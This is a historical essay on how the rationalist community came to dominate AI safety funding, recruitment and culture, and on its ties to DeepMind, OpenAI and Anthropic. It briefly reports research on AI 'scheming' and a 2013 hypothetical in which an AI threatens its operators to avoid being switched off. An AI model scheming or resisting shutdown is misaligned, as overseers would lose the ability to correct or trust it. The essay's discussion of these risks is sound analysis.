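MIRI's 2015 income of $1.6 million is a fair substitute for a 2014 figure, because MIRI probably didn't raise more the year before. On that basis, the field's funding grew about tenfold in three years, from $1.6 million to $16.86 million in 2017. Both figures leave out smaller grants and most of the income of Bostrom's institute, so the true growth was probably lower.

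Counting OpenAI changes these figures substantially, though most of its work in 2017 went into making AI more capable. Without its $10 million, the field grew about fourfold (6.86 ÷ 1.6 = 4.3) and Open Philanthropy's share falls to 34 per cent (2.36 ÷ 6.86). Growth continued after that. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on the cause over the past decade. Even $200 million would average $20 million a year, more than twelve times the figure for 2014.

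The size of the grants is evidence against the claim that money alone made the rationalists a hub. In 2016 Open Philanthropy promised CHAI, Russell's laboratory, eleven times as much as MIRI, and in 2017 it promised OpenAI eight times as much as MIRI. If money alone had determined the centre of AI safety, it would have been CHAI or OpenAI. The dates better fit the rival explanation that the community attracted the funders, because Thiel, Tallinn, McCaleb and Karnofsky all met the community before they gave money to AI safety.

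Funding then made the community more central, mainly because funders hired its members to decide who else should receive money. Muehlhauser, Beckstead and Dewey (a former MIRI research associate) became grant-makers, and Christiano advised them. An academic who wanted a grant for AI safety in 2017 would probably have had to convince someone who knew MIRI well. By 2024 Open Philanthropy had made more than 240 grants in its AI programme, so the grant-makers' judgements affected much of the field.

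### What depending on a few donors did

In a note on the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's staff warned that an organisation that gets too much of its income from one funder may become accountable mainly to that funder. The funder must then either give advice that nobody else balances or leave the organisation accountable to almost no one. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of MIRI's grants in 2019 and 2020, and of grants to two of EA's main organisations at around the same time.

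Donors clearly influenced which subjects grew. Open Philanthropy's advisers preferred research closely tied to current machine learning, and academics who did such work could now get grants for it. But MIRI did not simply follow donors' preferences. It announced a machine-learning programme in 2016 but gave it little attention from July 2017, after two of its researchers left. That October, it won a larger grant for a result from its older, more abstract programme, because one reviewer's enthusiasm outweighed the funder's general preference.

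The effect on public campaigning was probably greater. In 2016 Karnofsky feared that publicity would lead to exaggerated news reports and premature regulation, and turn AI researchers against the subject. He was willing to consider paying for policy analysis even if the analysts argued only against regulation. His worries were reasonable when AI systems posed few risks and the field needed researchers' goodwill. But there were so few large donors that one donor's view could keep a whole kind of work small. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a decade in which donors mostly paid to persuade elite institutions, and people from the movement moved into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

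MIRI had more freedom than most groups to turn to policy and public communication in 2023, because it still had money from the anonymous gift of 2021 and didn't need to convince a cautious foundation first. FLI, which also had donors outside Open Philanthropy, later began paying people to make videos about AI risk and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI in 2026 suggests that at least one of the field's main donors no longer objects to campaigning.

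Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety might become "too cozy with AI companies" and hesitate to propose anything that would hurt them. He was talking about the movement in general and did not accuse any donor of interfering. But a successful campaign to halt the most advanced AI research would reduce the value of some of its donors' investments.

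## Why this community, and not another, became the hub

Large donors began to back AI safety when the rationalists' forum, LessWrong, was nearly deserted. In December 2015, the month Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, a member proposed in *LessWrong 2.0* either rebuilding the site or turning it into an archive closed to new writing, and leaned towards the archive. In the previous 30 days, only seven people had earned more than 100 points of "karma", the site's measure of how much readers liked their contributions. The rationalists remained central to AI safety despite the forum's decline because their network no longer depended on it.

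### A quiet forum and a busy network

LessWrong's traffic began falling in early 2012, according to *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017*. Posting and commenting held up better until about 2015 and then dropped sharply. In *Data Analysis of LW*, the site's staff later called the next two years the "Great Decline".

The member who proposed closing the site compared it to a booster rocket, which falls away after lifting its payload. MIRI had found its donors and publicity, so Yudkowsky no longer needed to write essays to attract support. Members also had less left to say about rationality and were unsure whether newer interests such as effective altruism belonged on the forum. Oliver Habryka, who later rebuilt it, gave a more practical explanation in *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript*. Yudkowsky tired of moderating after the basilisk affair, and one angry user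 created hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked. The site ran on an old copy of Reddit's software, which gave moderators no way to stop him. Timelines records that they turned off downvoting altogether in December 2016. The attacks help explain the collapse, but the slow loss of readers from 2012 probably had more to do with the best writers leaving.

Those writers mostly moved to personal blogs, Facebook and Tumblr. LessWrong's wiki page *Rationalist Movement*, last properly edited in December 2017, describes Slate Star Codex as the scattered community's busiest meeting point. The member who wrote the 2015 proposal suspected that Alexander's blog attracted mainstream attention partly because it was safer to link to one man's writing than to LessWrong.

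In the Bay Area, conversation replaced some of the writing. A commenter on the proposal could go weeks without meeting anyone outside the community's social circle, and found it easier to raise an idea at a party or with housemates than to write an essay and have people judge whether it was in the right section. CFAR continued its workshops and ran SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, and Open Philanthropy gave grants for both. Effective altruists did much of the recruiting through university groups, conferences and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity.

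This suited people who already had friends in the network, but anyone else had trouble finding it. In late 2015, LessWrong's meetup map showed Brussels as one of the five meetups closest to Austin, Texas, partly because local organisers had moved to email lists and other channels that strangers would not see.

### The relaunch and the Alignment Forum

In November 2016 Anna Salamon of CFAR argued for reviving Less Wrong in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She argued that writers had no single place where people would reliably read a well-supported post and would object if its author later ignored their evidence. Without one, people could not build on each other's arguments, and she thought this mattered for AI safety in particular.

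Members had meanwhile agreed to make Matthew Graves, who posted as Vaniver, the site's "benevolent dictator for life". Graves had no plans for the site and let Habryka take over. Habryka had just left a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups. The forum's revival depended on institutions that its readers had helped to build. CEA gave the project $80,000 and CFAR provided a legal home, while a member gave another $10,000.

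Habryka thought that earlier attempts had failed because writers expected the site to decline again and saw no point in contributing. He promised the main contributors that he would keep it healthy for five years. He also changed the voting. Under his original plan, the weight of a person's vote depended on the karma that person had already earned:

vote weight = log₅(karma)

A member with 25 points would cast a vote worth 2, and a member with 3,125 points a vote worth 5. Habryka reasoned that people who regularly had good ideas would be better at recognising other people's. The rule also gives members the community already admires more control over which newcomers get read.

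The new site opened for testing on 20 September 2017 and serialised Yudkowsky's latest book to attract readers. It soon had about three-quarters as many people posting each month as in earlier years, and the typical post was twice as long, at around 1,000 words. More new users voted each month than ever before. But commenting stayed far below its old level, and overall numbers were flat because people left as fast as others arrived.

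The team's next project was a narrower site, which Habryka's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* described in October 2018 as "a new hub for technical AI alignment research" that would also help newcomers begin. Two decades earlier, its founders might have started a journal or a conference, according to their reasoning quoted on the wiki page *AI Alignment Forum*. They chose a forum because they expected people there to review work faster and more thoroughly. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in the forum's first three years.

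Membership did not depend on academic rank. According to Transformer, researchers had to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and the moderators did not consider a professional job in alignment sufficient. A gifted student without a degree could therefore join one of the field's main discussions.

### From reader to colleague

By the early 2020s a newcomer could go from a first blog post to a full-time job without leaving the network. A typical route ran like this:

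1. A student reads *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story or Slate Star Codex, often at about the age of 20, and follows links to longer arguments.
2. The student looks for a useful career, gets advice from 80,000 Hours, and meets other people considering the same change through a university EA group.
3. A fellowship provides training. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, began in 2021 and pairs early-career researchers with mentors in the field.
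4. The new researcher takes a desk in a shared office, such as Constellation in Berkeley, alongside people from several organisations. Habryka's team also ran offices in Berkeley that some researchers could use free of charge.
5. An employer hires someone its staff already know. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for the research group Dovetail, told Transformer how much easier this was than assessing "a random person from the internet".

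An employer can learn more about a candidate from a mentor who has watched them work for several months than from a degree certificate. But recruiting through fellowships filters out people who never came across the blogs or cannot move to Berkeley or London. The fellowships have also become very competitive. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compares the program's admission rate to Harvard's.

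In late 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy sent a questionnaire to 242 people, most of whom were doing or considering work on AI risk, engineered pandemics or other long-term problems. It probably took about three hours to complete, and they offered $200 for each reply and received 217. They asked what had most increased the good that respondents expected to do. By one measure, respondents gave about 40 per cent of the credit to organisations, 30 per cent to conversations with particular people, 15 per cent to books and other writing, and 10 per cent to groups and forums.

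Seven influences ranked highly on every measure Rose and Zabel used: 80,000 Hours, CEA, EA groups, Bostrom's Oxford institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong and CFAR ranked as highly on some measures but lower on others. University groups mattered more than other local groups. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40 and 55 per cent of the credit that respondents gave to groups of any kind.

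Rose thought most of these influences had occurred between 2015 and 2018, almost exactly the years when LessWrong was quietest. The survey suggests that EA organisations and personal contact kept people coming during that time. It is clearly biased, because Open Philanthropy's advisers chose whom to invite, and some of those advisers worked for organisations on the questionnaire. It also left out people whom the community had driven away, but even the respondents reported bad experiences with rationalist groups and writings more often than with others.

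Larger surveys of effective altruists show how the way in changed over a decade. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked when asked what had been important in getting them involved:

| Influence | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 44% | About 20% |
| 80,000 Hours | About 20% | 59% |
| Personal contact with effective altruists | About 30% | 45% |
| EA groups | About 10% | 31% |

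The 2024 survey recruited many respondents through 80,000 Hours, but excluding them lowers 80,000 Hours' share only to 53 per cent. These surveys cover the whole movement, including people who care mainly about poverty or animals, so they are only indirect evidence of how people came to AI safety. They suggest that rationalist writing was the main way in in 2014 and that EA organisations later overtook it. Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, was still important to a quarter of respondents in 2024. Among highly engaged respondents, 61 per cent cited contact in person, compared with 27 per cent of the less engaged.

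Personal recommendation worked partly because the field was tiny. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field employed the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and campaigning. He had put the total at 400 in 2022. For these figures, he listed organisations and guessed the size of each from its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its published work.

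McAleese's figures for earlier years are much less reliable. He applied each organisation's recent size to every year since its founding, so he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010 onward. He estimated about 50 technical researchers in 2015, but a reader who was around then remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the historical totals, and suspected that he was still missing many current researchers.

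His list does show that MIRI and Bostrom's institute dominated the field in 2015. Excluding DeepMind, the technical organisations that existed by then account for 26 positions, 20 of them at those two institutes. The proportion is rough because these staff numbers also date from after 2015. By 2025 the two largest technical teams on the list were at the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, and Anthropic, with 40.

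### A shared way of thinking

People who enter a field through the same readings, mentors and offices are likely to learn the same ideas about what counts as good work. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues studied this in four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge sustain each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI may arrive soon gives a student a reason to change careers. The student then does research and posts it on a forum, where other students read it and forecasters take it into account. Prizes offer outsiders money to work on questions the community has chosen.

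Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The student has left the community's institutions but still reads safety papers on its forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures that they will continue to influence debates about AI. This spread also helps to explain why the network survived both the decline of LessWrong and the bankruptcy of FTX.

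The student is imaginary, so the example does not show how common such careers are. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so their work does not establish that this one is unusually closed. Particle physicists also train one another's students, read the same preprints and hire people they know. The difference may be that physicists usually have to persuade university departments and public funding agencies, whose members do not all share their convictions.

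In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied what happened when the community's ideas reached the legal profession, which has strong traditions of its own. He interviewed 53 people and observed the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation of lawyers concerned with existential risk, from the inside. Lawyers who work for social change usually represent people with a grievance, but these lawyers wanted to represent future generations, who, as one of them pointed out, cannot give their opinion.

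They responded with what Bliss calls the "priorities methodology". They use formal procedures to choose their goals and strategies, aiming for the largest possible effect and less influence from cognitive biases. Bliss also describes norms of uncertainty, deliberative rationality and "supportive dissent". Regular readers of LessWrong would find these familiar, which suggests that lawyers took up the community's methods along with its conclusions. But Bliss traces the movement to academics in Oxford, so his findings are better evidence for the influence of Bostrom's circle than for that of the Berkeley rationalists.

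Bliss relied on volunteers and on an organisation that let him in, and people who had left in frustration were probably less likely to take part. He also thought the method might cause trouble as the movement grew. Lawyers who spend a long time comparing priorities may choose well, but they can struggle to mobilise others who want to get on with a case.

### The groups that might have led

University computer scientists were the obvious alternative to the rationalists. They had students, laboratories, public money and the authority to say what counted as a serious problem, but most of them had no professional reason to work on AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the way people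 feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A young academic needs publications and the support of senior colleagues, and could lose both by choosing an embarrassing subject. Yudkowsky, who has no degree and was not pursuing an academic career, did not face that risk.

Russell's centre at Berkeley shows that a university could host the work once a respected professor wanted it. But by the time alignment became popular with students, universities could no longer afford to train the most advanced systems. Transformer estimates that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. A doctoral student in computer science earned about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Academics could have entered the field cheaply earlier, but they didn't want to then. Many who later wanted to enter it felt they had to work for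 a company.

Researchers in AI ethics had a stronger claim to be the hub than computer scientists in general, because they already studied the harm that AI does. They could point to documented cases of discrimination, and they had their own conferences and organisations, such as the AI Now Institute, which opened in 2017. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics at major conferences from 2020 to 2025, slightly more than were purely on safety. But many ethics researchers thought catastrophic risk was the wrong thing to work on, so they did not become the hub for it.

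The ethicists' main objection is that speculation about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI systems already harm, many of them from marginalised groups. Some safety researchers reply that ethicists' recommendations are hard to act on, since an engineer cannot easily turn a demand for "justice" into a requirement that a program either meets or fails. The objection is stronger for attention than for money. Newspapers and legislatures have limited time, but Open Philanthropy's main alternatives to AI risk included global health and farm animals, so a dollar withheld from safety would not necessarily have gone to research on discrimination.

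Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety and ethics research had become. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. Overall, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. The share was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller did not get this much separation when they shuffled the labels or rewired the network at random. Five per cent of the papers provided over 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the overall within-field share to 90.7 per cent.

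The overall figure probably describes only about half of these authors. Roytburg and Miller labelled an author "mixed" if the author's papers contained keywords from both fields, and 51 per cent of the authors in the network were mixed. Their three percentages fit together if the calculation omits those people. For every collaboration between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, the separate figures imply 2.77 within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318), which gives:

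(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

An author could be labelled "mixed" for a single paper that mentions both "fairness" and "alignment". Still, the split is sharpest among people who publish on only one of the subjects. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and their conference data do not cover forum posts, so much of the rationalists' own work is missing. The rationalists may be further from AI ethics than they appear in these data.

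Arms-control and science-policy bodies had experience that everyone in AI safety lacked. The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957, and arms controllers knew how to draft treaties and check that countries obeyed them. But in 2015 no superintelligence existed to inspect, and no government was asking for limits on one. Specialists who did turn to AI had a more immediate problem in autonomous weapons. Little direct evidence shows why the rest stayed away, but lawmakers' reactions offer a clue. One of Bliss's interviewees said legislators often ask how they can think about existential risk with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

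Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is the most instructive case, because its founders accepted that the danger might be real. Huw Price, the philosopher who had defended the subject in the New York Times, set it up in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. It had Cambridge's prestige without LessWrong's reputation for oddity. But it did not concentrate on AI. Its researchers also studied biological and environmental dangers, and McAleese puts its full-time AI safety staff at only three in 2025.

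The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a related Cambridge institution, opened in 2016 and appears on McAleese's list with 25 staff. That number depends heavily on what counts as safety work. A reader who checked the figures in his earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) found five people on the centre's relevant page, including one already counted under CSER and another who did not seem to work on safety. Neither centre ran anything like LessWrong or 80,000 Hours, where thousands of strangers could discover the subject and find a way to work on it.

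CSER was not fully independent of the rationalists either, since Tallinn was also one of MIRI's most important supporters. So in 2015 no outside group believed the warning, put AI first and also wanted to recruit large numbers of people. This absence of rivals explains much of why the rationalists became the hub, but it would have mattered little if they had not spent years building a readership willing to change careers.

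### The price of working outside universities

Researchers in this network can share work quickly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which also host detailed discussions that few journals could match. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Posting on the forums skips formal peer review, but that is not a very high standard in computer science. Reviewing is unpaid and tedious, and enough academics have handed it to ChatGPT that a leading machine-learning conference expanded its ethics policy to condemn the practice.

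But when Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they gave reasons besides speed. Some said they were too busy, some did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, and others said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The last reason is the most worrying, because someone who shares none of a group's assumptions may be the most likely to spot its mistakes.

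One result is duplicated work. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers, attracted many newcomers from the safety community. Researchers in natural language processing, who had studied language models for years, complained that the newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and "rediscovered" methods that others had already published. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. These complaints don't prove the research is useless, but if a few admired people can send a large part of a small field in one direction, its researchers will be slow to notice when those people are wrong.

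Groupthink may also affect how researchers interpret their results. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with experiments on ape language from about 50 years earlier. Some of the scientists who taught apes to sign had been so eager to find language that they read too much into the animals' behaviour. The 2025 group warned that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of researchers who already expected powerful AI soon. These critics took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments. Their criticism gives outsiders a reason to repeat the work, but it does not show that any particular result is false.

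Friendship and marriage complicate the field's checks on AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, hired several researchers from the companies that make them. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and later took a senior safety post in the US government. Christiano is married to an AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grant-maker. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such connections in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

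The separation has also made the field somewhat less credible to the academics it would like to persuade. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some established researchers looked at the site's more confident claims and concluded that its members did not know enough to see the gaps in their knowledge. University researchers have an advantage with the public, because peer review and long training give people who cannot judge the work a reason to trust it.

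Some alignment researchers now want part of that system back. *An Alignment Journal* sets out plans for a new journal and promises an editorial board of respected researchers. The organisers' advisers include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Philanthropists will pay for the journal, and the organisers acknowledge that these funders will influence how it develops.

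## How the warnings helped to start the AI companies

The network that trained safety researchers also supplied founders, investors and early staff to the companies those researchers now worry about. On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, as quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman thought Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

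*Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that this could be read as trolling, since Yudkowsky had nearly lost hope that people would handle AI responsibly. Altman had a reason to make a prominent critic look complicit. But a taunt can be accurate, and other records bear on what he wrote. Critics of the rationalists, and some rationalists, have turned the same thought into a more serious argument:

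1. The founders of the leading AI companies met the idea of superintelligence, or the people who funded them, through the rationalists and their allies.
2. Without that contact, they would not have acted as they did.
3. Their companies made AI advance faster than it otherwise would have.
4. The net effect was harmful.

Each premise depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance, and each of the other three an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all four only a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). There is plenty of evidence about how the founders came across the idea, but much less about what they would have done without it.

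### DeepMind finds an investor

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, knew the community's ideas before he helped start the company. His doctoral thesis proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence and won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*. In 2011 he told Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong member who interviewed AI experts, that AI worried him more than any other risk this century.

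In August 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and video-game designer who had become a neuroscientist. They hoped to meet Peter Thiel, who supported the conference, and persuade him to invest in a company openly aiming at AGI. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of business. Thiel, a strong player himself, invited them back to make their pitch and became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn invested in later rounds and eventually owned about 1 per cent of the company.

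Altman's claim about DeepMind's funding is therefore well supported, at least if the institute's conference and donors share the credit with Yudkowsky. But Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build AGI when they arrived. Legg had worked for an earlier company of Ben Goertzel's, and Hassabis had been interested in AI since his teens. They might have found another investor, though few would have considered such a company in 2010. Money became much easier to find after neural networks began winning contests in 2012. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started a few years later or grown more slowly, but its founders would probably have kept trying.

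### An argument in October 2013

Dario Amodei, who later led research at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, came to AI safety as a critic of MIRI. On 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he met Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science student, to argue about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) described Amodei, Karnofsky and Steinhardt as members of the effective altruism community and published a list of disagreements and a 62-page edited transcript of the meeting.

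| Question | Amodei, with one or both of the other visitors | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Might an AI that maximises smiling faces fill the universe with them? | This kind of failure seems implausible | It illustrates a worrying class of failures |
| Could people build an AI that only answers questions? | Relatively plausible | Really hard |
| Could they inspect what such an AI was thinking? | It should not be too hard | Programs are often opaque at first, and only partly transparent later |
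| Will people rally behind safety? | It is relatively easy to get them to | It is hard |
| How should MIRI present problems to academics? | A description in English is enough | MIRI must first solve half or more of each problem |

Amodei thought much of the disagreement was about transparency, meaning whether people could understand an AI's reasoning and whether developers would try to. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) released, he argued that people who were only asking a machine questions could always switch it off. Yudkowsky imagined the machine replying that if they switched it off, tiny robots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei would still have switched it off, because keeping it running would require great confidence in its honesty. Yudkowsky also thought neural networks had fallen behind other methods. Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around".

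Karnofsky told MIRI that the problem was too big for its small team and needed to become an academic field like string theory. Muehlhauser replied that someone might use knowledge of how to build a friendly AI to build an unsafe one. Yudkowsky estimated that only 10 per cent of the work on friendly AI concerned its goals, and that the rest was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. If so, publishing safety work might give away much of the method for building AGI. Amodei recalled that Yudkowsky had even worried that efforts to make science more honest might speed up AI more than they helped safety.

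MIRI's leaders were therefore using a version of the acceleration argument against their own allies years before it became a common criticism. The transcript also makes it hard to describe Amodei as Yudkowsky's disciple. He took the problem seriously and found people in the community to argue with, but he rejected several of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism. Alexander dates Amodei's discussion of the risk to this meeting, although Amodei had already been on the 2011 call between Karnofsky and Tallinn.

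### OpenAI and the fear of Google

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, some people who feared superintelligence also feared that one company would control it. Elon Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Musk says Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life.

In February 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His reasons were largely the rationalists'. He wrote that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, just as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands without bearing them any ill will. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic.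 In a second post he asked governments to regulate such machines, and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for reading drafts of both posts.

Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz govern it. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not give. The following February he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

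The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, and six days later Scott Alexander objected to its openness in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr Good. But if Dr Good publishes his methods, Dr Amoral can download them and switch on the machine while Dr Good is still testing it.

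Alexander acknowledged that openness made more sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. In that case, sharing the technology would stop one company from gaining too much power. But if AI improved suddenly, there would be little time between everyone having a useful AI and somebody having a dangerous one. People in the field had told him that competition was growing, and he suspected that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who no longer expected anyone to cooperate.

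His essay, the best-known rationalist objection to the founders' plan, reached them within weeks. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent it to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant that everyone should benefit, and that sharing the science was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The founders privately accepted part of the objection but went ahead with their plan.

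Yudkowsky took OpenAI's launch much harder. Big Think quotes him as saying it was the day he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". In remarks on the website Quotewise, he traced OpenAI to a conference on the risk of AI disaster and called it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". The conference was presumably FLI's meeting in Puerto Rico, which Musk attended but Altman did not.

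These records show that Altman and Musk knew the community's arguments and used them to justify OpenAI. They are weaker evidence that the arguments caused the two men to act. Two ambitious investors might have started an AI laboratory in 2015 anyway, when the subject was already attracting talent and money, and Musk might have found another reason to think he could do better than Google. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, each man accused the other of less noble motives. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of the company and wanted it to pass to his children.

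The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them before they were suing each other. But Altman was trying to recruit Musk and may have stressed what Musk wanted to hear. Fear of an unsafe or all-powerful Google seems to have shaped OpenAI's purpose and probably brought in Musk's money. Without that fear, Altman might have founded a different laboratory, perhaps later and probably not as a charity.

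### Anthropic's closer ties

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. In a 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, he said the safety team was himself and Paul Christiano, with a third member about to join. He feared an "arms race" in which companies would neglect safety to finish first, and hoped they would cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

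Alexander describes years of conflict between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, which Brockman usually won. Amodei left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, which they presented as a company that would put safety first. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX put in about $500 million the following year. Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, joined the staff in 2025.

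The community did more to start Anthropic than to start either of the older companies. It connected some of the founders, provided much of the early funding and supplied the reason for leaving OpenAI. But by 2020 Dario Amodei had helped to build GPT-3, the largest language model of its time, and could probably have found ordinary investors. Google and Amazon later gave Anthropic billions of dollars without sharing EA's concerns. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", so EA's ties to the company are easier to document than its present influence there.

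### How much faster, and compared with what

Few people doubt that the three companies sped up AI in some way. DeepMind's victories at Go drew researchers and money into the field. OpenAI showed that making language models much larger made them much more capable, and ChatGPT led Google to rush out a rival within months. Safety research also contributed, which partly confirmed Muehlhauser's worry that it would help people build AI. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published an early method for training an AI on people's preferences. They wanted machines to learn goals that programmers could not write down, but the method also turned erratic language models into products that millions of people would use.

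Large language models also had other causes. In 2017, Google researchers with no evident connection to the rationalists invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. Chipmakers improved the necessary hardware largely to run video games. Given these advances, another company would probably have trained very large models eventually, so the community's contribution is best thought of as making the technology arrive some number of years earlier. Nobody can measure that number well, but two or three years is easier to defend than twenty.

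Whether the earlier arrival did harm depends mainly on what people would have done with the extra time. Even two years might have mattered enormously if they had used them to solve alignment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy mentioned the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of EA's concern about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up progress. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect was clearly bad.

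OpenAI argued for an early start in a plan it published in February 2023. Many of its staff thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon but improve slowly. They argued that an early start would make it easier for companies and governments to coordinate, and might leave fewer powerful computers available to the first AGI, which would limit how suddenly it could improve. This answers one of Muehlhauser's worries from 2012, that people could copy a new AI onto billions of existing machines. But the argument holds only if starting early does not itself cause a rush to build computers, and the success of ChatGPT set off such a rush.

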